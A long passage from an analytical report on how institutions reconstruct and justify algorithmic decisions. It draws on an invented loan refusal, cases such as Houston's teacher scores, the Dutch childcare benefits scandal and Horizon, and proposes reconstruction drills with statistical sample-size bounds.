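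Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a model pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. The model treated both groups alike, but its internal values differed between them. When the researchers injected that difference into certain layers, at up to 40 times its normal size, they could reverse nearly all the decisions in one direction. This shows that the model held information that could change its decisions, but not that the information changed any refusal made without the injection. The researchers also could not trace the information to particular features inside the model.

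Analysts may also disagree about what they have found. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the circuit (the set of internal connections) behind one language task in GPT-2 small, a small, old model. Varying the settings within the range of published practice gave 7,561 usable analyses. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements about the model 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common in the late ones. A bank's expert and an applicant's expert could contradict each other without either making an obvious mistake. Nobody knows whether larger models behave the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such analyses are often incomplete and become much harder as models grow.

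For now, the bank should start with counterfactual tests, which are cheaper than interpretability tools and easier for the applicant's expert to repeat. The bank may also lose little by leaving interpretability tools for later. *Pando* (2026) notes that in many tests of these tools, researchers can get the hidden information just by questioning the model, so it is hard to tell what the tools add.

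### Whether explanations weaken accountability

Most of these methods grew out of the hope that explanations would help people hold institutions to account. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations given after a decision can make this harder. People tend to blame whoever seems to have acted for reasons, so they may blame an algorithm when its decisions come with reasons. An explanation of what applicants could change may suggest that they had control over the outcome and are therefore responsible for it. Designers choose which explanations people see, so they can encourage both impressions and use the explanations to argue that they don't need to be regulated.

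*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), by three of the same researchers, found little support for the claim about blaming the algorithm. In three studies with 1,153 people in total, simple explanations had no effect on how much participants blamed the AI system, its developers or its users. When the explanation was openly discriminatory, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI system. This suggests that an explanation can direct blame to the right people if it reveals something wrong. The studies did not measure how much participants blamed the person refused, so the claim about applicants remains open.

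In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual, which tells people what to change to get a different decision, gives them more power to get what they want. But Pamuk argues that it also gives whoever selects it power over them, because they have to take the advice on trust and may be unable to question the system behind it. In one of Pamuk's examples, a child protection algorithm tells parents what to change to keep their child. They can hardly refuse, even if the advice is intrusive and makes no sense to them.

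The table of counterfactual tests shows the same problem that Pamuk describes for governments, although a loan applicant can at least try another bank. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that debt payments of €450 would have led to an approval. The applicant might then spend a year paying off debts to make up for the bank's mistake, without ever learning that it had overlooked €600 a month of income.

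That is a good reason not to let the bank choose the explanation alone, but the applicant should still get one. Without it, the bank has at least as much power and the applicant has nothing to check. The bank should report every change it tested that would have reversed the refusal, and separate errors in its data from facts about the applicant. It should also let the applicant, who knows about the second income, propose changes to test. A court or its expert can then repeat the tests on the stored model. An explanation that holds up when the tests are repeated is useful evidence, whatever the bank's motive for offering it.

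Lima and colleagues (2022) recommend using models that people can understand directly, where possible, over adding explanations afterwards. That would avoid many disputes about attribution, but it can disadvantage applicants. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a simple logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 of 5,095 good borrowers as likely defaulters, while their complex model flagged 40. A better-designed simple model might close some of that gap, so a bank should try one before deciding that it needs the complex one.

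Pamuk's own proposal is a "system-level justification", which would use standards set through politics to defend how a system distributes benefits and burdens. Counterfactual tests can contribute if someone runs them on thousands of cases, as Agarwal and colleagues did with neighbourhoods. They can show that living in a particular district lowers applicants' scores by nine points, but not whether a lender should be allowed to count the district.

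## How institutions fared when decisions were challenged

The loan refusal is invented, but schools, tax authorities, insurers and regulators have had to account for real decisions long afterwards. García-Maceiras's three categories of opacity (in the model, in the process and in the division of responsibility) help compare what went wrong in six of these cases.

### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with a statistical model called EVAAS, which belonged to the software company SAS. The model estimated how much a teacher's students had gained on standardised tests compared with the state average. The software then divided the estimate by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was:

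index = estimated gain / standard error.

Teachers with an index below −2 were in the lowest of five bands. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. They wanted to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but nobody in Houston could tell them. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores it received or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than a teacher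 would get but still could not reproduce the scores.

Correcting a known mistake was also difficult because each score depended on other teachers' results. The district would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might have changed other teachers' scores. The district gave this as its reason for not recalculating individual scores.

The district argued that the constitution did not entitle teachers to replicate a score to the last decimal point. The court replied that the last decimal point could matter, because an index of −2.01 put a teacher in a different band from −1.99. The court relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's urine samples had been destroyed. A general description of the laboratory's methods had not been enough, because the controllers needed to test the samples themselves.

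On 4 May 2017 the court let the teachers go ahead with their claim that the procedure was unfair because they could not check their scores. It dismissed their other claims, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way to judge teachers, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

The court reasoned that if a public body cannot combine a secret algorithm with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy, not to make SAS publish its code. The parties settled before a trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reported the settlement that October, including $237,000 for the union's legal fees. According to the American Federation of Teachers' press release *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district may not dismiss a teacher over a score that the teacher cannot independently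 test. The announced terms do not include recalculating past scores.

The main failure was the division of responsibility. The district had to answer to teachers for scores it could not calculate, and SAS, which could calculate them, did not answer to the teachers. The model made matters worse because each score depended on many others. Even with the code, a teacher would have needed the test results of other teachers' students to reproduce a score.

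### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. One of its tools was a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as scoring applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and it changed as it learned from experience.

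A civil servant had to review each flagged application by hand but, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), received no information about why the score was high. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that when parents challenged the system, officials said they themselves could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Neither account establishes whether the inputs had disappeared or the officials only lacked permission to see them. If they lacked permission, somebody else in the tax authority could have answered the parents.

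The Tweede Kamer's parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. According to a summary by Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, the report found that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed. The whole cabinet offered its resignation over the report.

On 11 November 2019 a junior minister promised to send parents their own files within a month. In a debate on 4 March 2026, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*, the MP Jimmy Dijk counted 2,304 days since that promise and said that parents were still waiting for documents. Several MPs asked about a practice under which officials told parents whether they had been labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, but not why. The government's own staff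 had warned in a memo of September 2025 that withholding documents conflicted with administrative law. The junior minister responsible had written to parliament that the benefits service always followed the law and had since changed the practice.

Some records turned up after officials had made decisions without them. The body that compensates parents treats a parent as wronged unless it can show that the authority asked at least twice for missing information before cutting the benefit. It says it learned only in 2024 of a database listing the letters sent and the replies received. The benefits service had been using the database all along and still uses it.

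The government's audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, examined the database in *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026). The auditors selected 130 parents who had already received compensation. Of these, 124 had received it because the compensation body could not show enough requests for information, and the other six because they said they had replied and nobody could find the reply. The database listed 130 request letters and 129 reminders for the 130 parents, and showed that ten of the 124 had sent information in. The auditors could not find the six missing replies either.

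The database holds only the dates of the letters, and its access records from 2007 to 2019 have expired, so nobody can establish who was able to change an entry. The auditors still found no reason to suspect tampering, because the number of letters in the database almost exactly matched a separate register of letters sent, kept by a different department, and each entry showed when it was last changed. This shows how an independent record can partly make up for a missing one.

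The newly discovered records may not help parents. The compensation body had given parents the benefit of the doubt, and the records suggest that the authority did send many of the letters it previously could not show it had sent. A dispatch date does not prove that a parent received the letter, though, or show why the risk model flagged anyone. Poor record-keeping and divided responsibility explain most of what went wrong. The model may also have been hard to explain, but most parents never reached the stage where they could find out.

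### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' value shortly before. Unlike in the other cases, regulators had to reconstruct the combined effect of many firms' decisions rather than one decision about one person.

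The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, published their joint findings on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash. They traced its start to a fund company that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. As trading grew more frantic, volume rose and the program sold faster.

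The selling rule can be stated in one sentence, but it was hard to reconstruct what everyone else had done. A single exchange handled the futures and could link orders to accounts. Share trading was spread across many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records, and regulators had no common customer identifier to track a trader across them.

Even the futures records did not establish the cause of the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, although the exchange had his orders on file. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

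Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed to address the scattered records with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that tracks every order for US shares and listed options from creation to execution or cancellation. Brokers did not start reporting to it until June 2020. Before then, the exchanges had to agree on a plan, and the first contractor lost the job in 2019.

The database now takes in hundreds of billions of records a day. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the industry would spend about $2.4 billion to set up the system and $1.7 billion a year to comply with it. By the mid-2020s, running the central database alone cost roughly $200 million a year.

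The system has since come under pressure over cost and privacy. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors. Regulators can still track a customer by a code, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for funding the database, which had let exchanges pass the whole cost on to brokers. The SEC also began a wider review of the system that year.

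The audit trail would make the share-trading part of such an investigation much faster. It does not cover futures, where the 2010 crash began, so regulators would still have to combine two sets of records. It also records orders but not the programs that generated them, so an investigator would have to ask the firm that ran a program to find out that it was selling 9% of the volume regardless of price.

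### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. From 1999 it showed shortfalls in the accounts of many branches. Prosecutors, usually the Post Office itself, charged more than 900 of the subpostmasters who ran those branches with offences such as theft and false accounting.

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Before 1999, a statute required prosecutors who relied on computer records to show that the computer was working properly. Its repeal meant that subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault to challenge the computer's figures, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and the detailed transaction data.

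The records therefore existed, but the Post Office often did not obtain or disclose them. In December 2019, after several hundred subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024, without a court examining each case.

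Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, when the presumption was still in force. One difficulty is deciding which systems a new rule should cover. Requiring prosecutors to prove that every device is reliable could delay ordinary cases that depend on a text message or a breath test, but limiting the requirement to complicated software would mean defining what counts as complicated.

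If a British court applied the presumption to the loan refusal, the applicant would need to show some sign of a fault before the court questioned the score. The applicant could point to the missing second income, but only if the bank had disclosed the figures it used.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, used a program called nH Predict for elderly patients who needed care after leaving hospital. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) says the program compares a patient with about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had let the program decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and that only its medical directors make coverage decisions.

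The surviving claims concern a promise in the insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. To resolve them, the court needs to know who decided and how much they relied on the prediction. It has less need to know how the program calculated it. On 9 March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over, among other things:

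- policies and training material for the relevant claims, going back to January 2017;
- documents about the program's purpose and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement;
- the records and membership of the company's internal AI review board;
- the names of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients.

The order covers the period from 2017, more than two years before the company began using nH Predict, so that the patients can compare its practices before and after. Records kept only from the day a system starts would not allow that comparison.

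The court refused to order disclosure of the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines because they were not relevant to a claim about a broken promise. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* cites the case as evidence that systems are usually opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity. The company did resist disclosure, which supports that view. But the court never asked anyone to explain how the program reached a prediction, so the order cannot show whether a prediction would have been easy to explain.

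Identifying the people involved also took time. UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had taken part in such decisions across the whole group of patients, so the court settled for a sample of 300 decisions. The original deadline was 30 March. According to Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the company blamed the difficulty of collecting records that went back almost nine years, and by then it had reviewed more than 40,000 documents. The court extended the deadline to 29 April, and then, in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026), gave the company until 6 May to supply the names. In total, the company had eight weeks to identify who took part in the 300 decisions. It could have done so immediately if each decision record had included a field for their names.

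Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with a model that it has documented unusually well. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published impact assessment and a peer review of the model with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

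The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. Reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the tree because people could understand it. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse, and officers do not see the rules or the system's analysis. The assessment mentions audit trails, change logs and a record of overrides, though many of these documents are not public.

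Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums and closely read the groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts. In one post, a traveller with a four-hour stop in Canada had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay. The officer refused the visa because the traveller's assets were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The friend who posted the letter asked whether the sum was too small. Others asked whether a US visa would speed things up or whether a family should apply together. Forum users compared refusals and worked out rules of thumb, such as showing proof of property or a letter from an employer.

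The researchers did not check these rules of thumb against the department's criteria, so their accuracy is unknown. Das and colleagues conclude that the published documents serve auditors better than applicants. This is convincing, but whether the algorithm is to blame is unclear. Officers make every refusal, and the letter in the example gives a reason without saying how much money would have been enough. A better refusal letter would probably have helped this traveller more than a complete diagram of the decision tree.

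The study also does not test whether the department could reconstruct a refusal, because nobody in it formally challenged one. The department may be able to do so from its internal records, but the applicants had no way to find out.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six cases. "Responsibility" includes cases in which one organisation held the evidence and another had to answer for the decision.

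| Case | Who asked | What could be recovered | What could not | Time | Consequence | What mainly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Teachers and their union | The scores and the general method | The calculation behind a teacher's score | Three years from lawsuit to ruling | No dismissals over scores that teachers cannot test | Responsibility: the vendor kept its method secret and the district checked nothing |
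| Dutch benefits | Parents and parliament | Dates of many letters | For many parents, why officials suspected them | More than six years after the promise of files | The cabinet resigned; compensation continues | Process and responsibility |
| Flash crash | Two US regulators | The sequence of trades and the large sale | An agreed account of the cause | Almost five months | The Consolidated Audit Trail | Process: scattered records without shared identifiers |
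| Horizon | Subpostmasters | Bugs and remote access, after a long lawsuit | The true accounts in many individual cases | About 20 years from the first shortfalls to the judgment | Courts and Parliament quashed convictions | Responsibility: undisclosed evidence, aided by the legal presumption |
| nH Predict | Patients and families | Policies and names, under a court order | Code, rules and data, which the court did not order | Over two years from lawsuit to order | Undecided | Responsibility: a dispute over who decided |
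| Canadian visas | Applicants, informally | The system's general design | The standard an officer applied | No formal challenge | None | Process: vague reasons for refusal |

In all of these cases, better records, clearer reasons or earlier disclosure would have answered much of what people were asking. Model complexity was not the main obstacle in any of them. The Canadian model and the fund's selling program were simple, and Horizon was ordinary accounting software, though large and full of faults. Complexity played some part in Houston, where scores depended on one another, and perhaps in the Netherlands, where the model kept changing. The complexity of the flash crash came from simple programs reacting to each other.

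Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports and WIRED its machine learning model for ranking welfare recipients, along with the training data and user manuals. This allowed the journalists to reconstruct how the model scored people, and they found that being a woman, a parent or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's risk score. They studied the system as a whole. Reconstructing one person's score would also have required that person's data and the version of the model used to calculate it.

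Busuioc and colleagues warn that a focus on complexity can make secrecy worse. If everyone assumes that nobody can understand the model, an institution can offer its own explanation instead of the underlying records, and no outsider can check it. The air traffic controllers in the case behind the Houston ruling received such an explanation, but they needed the samples.

The six cases do not show that complexity is unimportant. Secrecy or missing records may end a dispute before anyone has to interpret the model. If SAS had given Houston's teachers everything, they might still have found the calculation too complicated to check. None of the six systems was a large language model. In the loan case, the bank could disclose every record it has and still be unable to say why the summary left out the second income. Complexity will probably matter more as institutions rely on large language models,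 but these cases provide no evidence about how much.

### Why court cases are a selected sample

The cases here are well known because something went badly wrong. An institution that can reconstruct a decision in a week will often satisfy the person who complained, or correct the mistake, before the dispute reaches court. Disputes that reach judgment therefore probably make reconstruction seem to fail more often than it does. They may also make secrecy seem more important than it is, because a court can order a company to hand over documents but cannot make a neural network understandable.

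Other failures never come to light. The Houston teachers had a union to pay for a lawsuit, and the UnitedHealth patients joined together. A person who is refused a small loan or a visitor visa usually has neither option, and may not know that software was involved. Potter reports that private Medicare insurers refused 3.2 million requests for care in 2023 and that patients appealed only about 12% of the refusals. More than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

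The lawsuit over nH Predict contains a more extreme example. The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, which they call a "90% error rate", but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, these figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with the other 99,800 refusals never reviewed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed refusals were right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably below 90%, but we can't tell from the appeals how far below.

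## Measuring opacity and the capacity to reconstruct

Court cases are a poor guide to how often institutions can reconstruct their decisions, so a bank that wants to know has to test itself on ordinary decisions. It can rate how opaque its systems are and how well it could cope with that opacity. It can also try to reconstruct archived decisions. García-Maceiras proposes both, but only the reconstruction attempts produce countable results.

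### Two quantities without a scale

In *Tolerance for Opacity*, García-Maceiras names two quantities for a bank to compare. The first, aggregate institutional opacity (AIO), combines opacity in the model (MO), in the process (PO) and in the division of responsibility (AO):

AIO = *f*(MO, PO, AO).

He says only that *f* is not a simple sum. A very complex model may be manageable if the logs are good and one manager clearly answers for the result. Moderate opacity in all three places may be worse than a lot in one, because the bank then has nothing to fall back on. In the loan case, an investigator who cannot understand the scoring model needs the logs and, if those have gaps, the former vendor.

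The second quantity, institutional reconstructibility capacity (IRC), is the bank's ability to counter opacity. It depends on detailed logs, control over model versions, technical expertise, independent validation, clear responsibilities and access to vendors' components.

Neither opacity nor the capacity to reconstruct has a unit or a scale. García-Maceiras wants opacity "assessed qualitatively and comparatively", prefers broad bands to exact scores, and warns of a "metric illusion" in which a precise number hides a fragile system. The warning is sound, because if two banks each rated their model opacity at 7 out of 10, nobody could tell whether they meant the same thing. But he also says that treating tolerance for opacity as a formal variable enables "cross-institutional comparability", which is hard to achieve without a common scale.

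He comes closest to a measurement with an optional Reconstructibility Stress Coefficient (RSC), which lowers a bank's estimated capacity according to the difficulties it meets in drills:

IRC_eff = IRC − RSC.

To use this, a bank that failed half its drills would have to decide how many points a failed drill is worth, so it would be simpler to report the failures.

### How a reconstruction drill works

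García-Maceiras describes a drill in five steps. For the loan they would be:

1. An examiner picks a past decision, such as the refusal of 3 March 2025.
2. A team rebuilds it from archived data, model versions and governance documents.
3. The examiner records how long this takes.
4. The examiner judges whether the resulting account is coherent and whether the evidence supports it.
5. The examiner notes where the team depended on a particular person or outside company.

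The drill tests whether the bank can retrieve the decision, not whether the score was statistically correct. This makes it useful for refused loans, where the bank has no repayments to check the score against. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes work by Solozobov that separates the two questions in the same way, so that an institution can keep checking its evidence even if the right answer is never known.

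The fourth step leaves the most room for error, because a team can cover gaps in the record with a plausible story. The examiner should split the account into single statements, such as "the clerk opened only the summary", and ask for the record that supports each one. Having someone play the applicant's lawyer would also help.

The fifth step matters because a drill may succeed only because one engineer remembers where the old model is. García-Maceiras lists reliance on a few specialists, lengthening reconstruction times and trouble retrieving old model versions as early warnings. The bank can repeat the drill without the engineer to see whether it still succeeds.

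Nobody appears to have published results from drills on individual lending decisions, but supervisors have run related exercises. The European Central Bank's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018) covers 25 large banks that the ECB supervises. In a "fire drill", the banks had to report selected liquidity figures under time pressure, and their internal auditors checked the results. According to KPMG's *BCBS 239 thematic review* (2016), the notice could be as short as 48 hours.

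Some banks could not deliver group-wide figures in time, and some subsidiaries missed the deadline for their own figures. The wider review found that audit trails did not exist for every area of risk, so internal auditors could not trace some of the changes staff had made by hand. The ECB does not say how many banks failed the drill. It asked for totals, whereas a reconstruction drill concerns one decision made months earlier.

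For *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), investigators from the US health department's Office of Inspector General bought 40 products in shops and tried to trace each one back to a farm or the border. They fully traced five. For 31 others they could identify only the companies that had probably handled the product, and for the remaining four they could not do even that. For one bag of flour, a storage company had to name every farm that had supplied wheat in the previous harvest season.

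The success rate was 12.5% or 90%, depending on whether a probable trace counts as a success. Banks should report the same three outcomes separately: complete reconstructions, reconstructions that leave several possible histories, and failures.

### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions reconstructed | Complete reconstructions divided by all drills | A lenient examiner may count partial reconstructions as complete |
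| Median time | The middle time across all drills, with each failure counted as over the limit | Leaving out the failures makes the bank look faster |
| Missing fields | Required fields not found, divided by all required fields | A lost timestamp counts as much as a lost summary |
| Replay match rate | Matching replays divided by all drills | Leaving out decisions that the bank could not replay inflates the rate |
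| Dependence | Drills that needed a particular person or vendor, divided by all drills | Staff may not mention the help they received |

The match rate can depend heavily on the denominator. If the bank can replay 14 of 20 decisions and all 14 match, the rate is 100% when measured over replays but 70% when measured over all drills.

Nian and colleagues suggest measures that a computer could calculate from the logs. One is the share of actions that appear in the record, and another is the share of required fields kept for each action. A bank that logged every query to the credit bureau but kept only two of the four required fields would score 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. They also propose counting the actions with a complete chain of responsibility and the rules that someone can check from the record.

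They treat the time it takes to detect a violation as useful information, but not as part of the test of whether a system is auditable. In a dispute, the test has to include the time taken, because a reconstruction finished after the court's deadline may be worthless.

Missing material is also hard to count because a log may not show whether a step, such as an override, never happened or was simply not recorded. Nian and colleagues leave this problem open. Software that explicitly records "no override" would avoid the ambiguity.

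*Auditable Climate Risk Intelligence from Fragmented ESG Data* (2026) reports an automated measure for a system that flags anomalies in companies' climate data. The measure, "audit trace completeness", is the share of flagged anomalies whose record contains four consistent stages: source, data transformation, detection and escalation. The full system scored 94.7% and recovered an average of 3.9 stages. Without its replay component, it scored 61.2% and recovered an average of 2.4.

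The last two figures are barely consistent. If 61.2% of the cases had all four stages, those cases alone would bring the average to 2.448, so the rest must have had almost none. Perhaps failures in the records usually affected all four stages at once, or one of the figures is wrong.

A bank could calculate a measure like this for every loan, while drills would cost too much to run that often. But a complete set of stages does not show that anyone could defend the decision, so the bank would still need drills to test that.

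### How many drills are enough

Suppose the bank runs 20 drills on randomly chosen decisions and reconstructs every one. If it cannot reconstruct a share *p* of all its decisions, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. At that rate, a bank that refuses 10,000 loans a year would be unable to reconstruct almost 1,400 of those refusals.

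Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. A quick approximation for any number of successful drills *n* is 3/*n*. A single failure makes a large difference:

| Drills | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The bank has to set the number of drills in advance. If it responds to a failure by adding drills until the bound looks acceptable, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

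Auditors often accept less certainty. The US housing department (HUD, 2011) gives its auditors sample sizes for 90% confidence when they expect no exceptions: 48 cases if they can tolerate an exception rate of 5%, and 23 if they can tolerate 10%. The formula above gives 45 and 22, so the department's figures are slightly stricter.

These bounds apply only to the group of decisions the examiner sampled from. Reconstructing all 59 sampled refusals from last month is little evidence that the bank could reconstruct refusals from March 2025, when it used an older model and a different vendor. Random sampling can also miss rare kinds of decision. If clerks overrode the model in 2% of cases, 59 random drills would have a 30% chance of including no overrides.

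The bank can sample such groups separately, but the number of drills rises quickly. Four retrainings have produced five versions of the scoring model, and testing each one to the 5% level would take 295 drills. A sensible bank would concentrate on the versions behind the most refusals and on the period before the change of vendor, where it has most reason to expect gaps.

### Random cases and short notice

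The calculation is worthless if the staff under test choose the cases, because a bank that cannot reconstruct 10% of its decisions could pass every drill by choosing cases only from the other 90%.

The examiner should draw cases from a list that the bank keeps for another purpose, such as its register of letters sent. If the examiner draws them from the database of decision records, a refusal that left no record can never be selected. The food investigators avoided this problem by starting with products on the shelf.

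An unannounced drill prevents staff from repairing the record first. With a week's warning, they could find the engineer who remembers the old system, ask the former vendor for a favour and fill in a missing form, so the drill would measure how well they prepare for drills. *Frustrated authorities resort to BCBS 239 ‘fire drills’*, a trade-press article, reports that both the ECB and the Swiss regulator Finma have made impromptu data requests to banks. In 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration could demand food companies' records only if it reasonably believed that a product was dangerous. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the agency seek authority to request them at any time.

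Staff should not know which case is coming, but they should have as much time to answer as they would in a real dispute. A supervisor might want figures within two days, whereas the GDPR generally allows a month to answer a person's request for their data. Banks that could meet any deadline they are likely to face would fail a test with a two-hour limit.

### Whether an auditor can find what the bank kept

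A bank may have kept everything and still fail a drill because nobody can find the right file. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, measured this effect with QuantHarness, their system for AI agents that write and test trading strategies. They gave an AI auditor, GPT-5.5, 44 records of the system's work, each in three forms:

- files organised by stage, with descriptive names, links and an index;
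- the same files, identified only by numbers;
- the final outputs and summaries alone.

For each record, the auditor had to find 12 or 13 items, such as the validation report and the approved code, and return the exact location and hash of each. The researchers then tried to replay the checks and the approval process from what the auditor had found.

| Form of the record | Requested evidence recovered | Successful replays |
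|---|---|---|
| Organised | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| Same files, unorganised | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final outputs only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

Replaying a decision required a complete set of inputs, so recovering 43.2% of the evidence was not enough for even one replay. In 14 of the records, the researchers had altered a strategy after its approval and turned off the check that should have stopped it. The organised records let them replay these violations too, as an investigator would want.

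The comparison exaggerates the benefit of organised files. The auditor could make only 12 calls to its search tools, and only the organised version let it look up several items in one call. In some cases, the auditor searching the unorganised files had fewer calls than items to find. The version containing final outputs was bound to score badly, because the researchers also counted items it did not contain. A person with a week to search would probably recover more than 43.2% from the unorganised files.

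The perfect score also has a margin of error. By the formula above, the upper bound on the failure rate after 44 successes is 6.6%. But the records came from only 30 tasks, and counting each task once raises the bound to 9.5%.

A drill should record whether missing evidence was never kept or could not be found in time. Either failure leaves a bank without the evidence at the deadline, but better logging would not help if the bank's problem is a missing index.

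### What an outsider can reconstruct

Those measures require access to the institution's files, which an applicant does not have. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what a member of the public could learn about how people control AI agents and answer for the agents' actions. They coded 63 public documents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation.

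| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints before important actions | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The documents describe what agents do far better than they describe how anyone could stop, correct or challenge their actions. The only clear account of how to challenge an action came from general work on designing contestable AI, not from a description of a working agent.

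The size of the gap depends on how one scores partial descriptions. If only clear descriptions count, 59% of the documents cover traces and 2% cover challenges. If each partial description earns half a point, the figures become 77% and 24%. One person did all the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with a lot of technical detail. They stress that the results do not show how many systems lack these controls, because a company may have controls it does not publish.

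They argue that detailed traces can become a substitute for accountability, leaving users to prove a mistake after it is too late to prevent it. A bank that measured only its logs could make the same error. It could add an outside test to its drills by giving someone only what the applicant received, such as the two-line letter. That person would try to work out which facts counted against the applicant and how to challenge the refusal.

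### Counting poor records twice

García-Maceiras's two quantities overlap. He lists poor logging and weak version control under process opacity, and good logging and version control under capacity. If the bank loses its logs from March 2025, that single failure raises its opacity and lowers its capacity.

Suppose a bank rates its opacity at 5 and its capacity to reconstruct decisions at 7 on the same ten-point scale. If losing the logs raises opacity by one point and lowers capacity by one point, the bank's margin falls from two points to zero. A more complex model that added one point of opacity but left capacity unchanged would reduce the margin by only one point. Responsibility is also counted twice, because unclear duties and poor access to a vendor's components raise opacity and lower capacity.

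A supervisor might want to penalise poor records heavily, since a bank can control its records more easily than its model's complexity. If so, the supervisor should give records an explicit weight that everyone can see and dispute.

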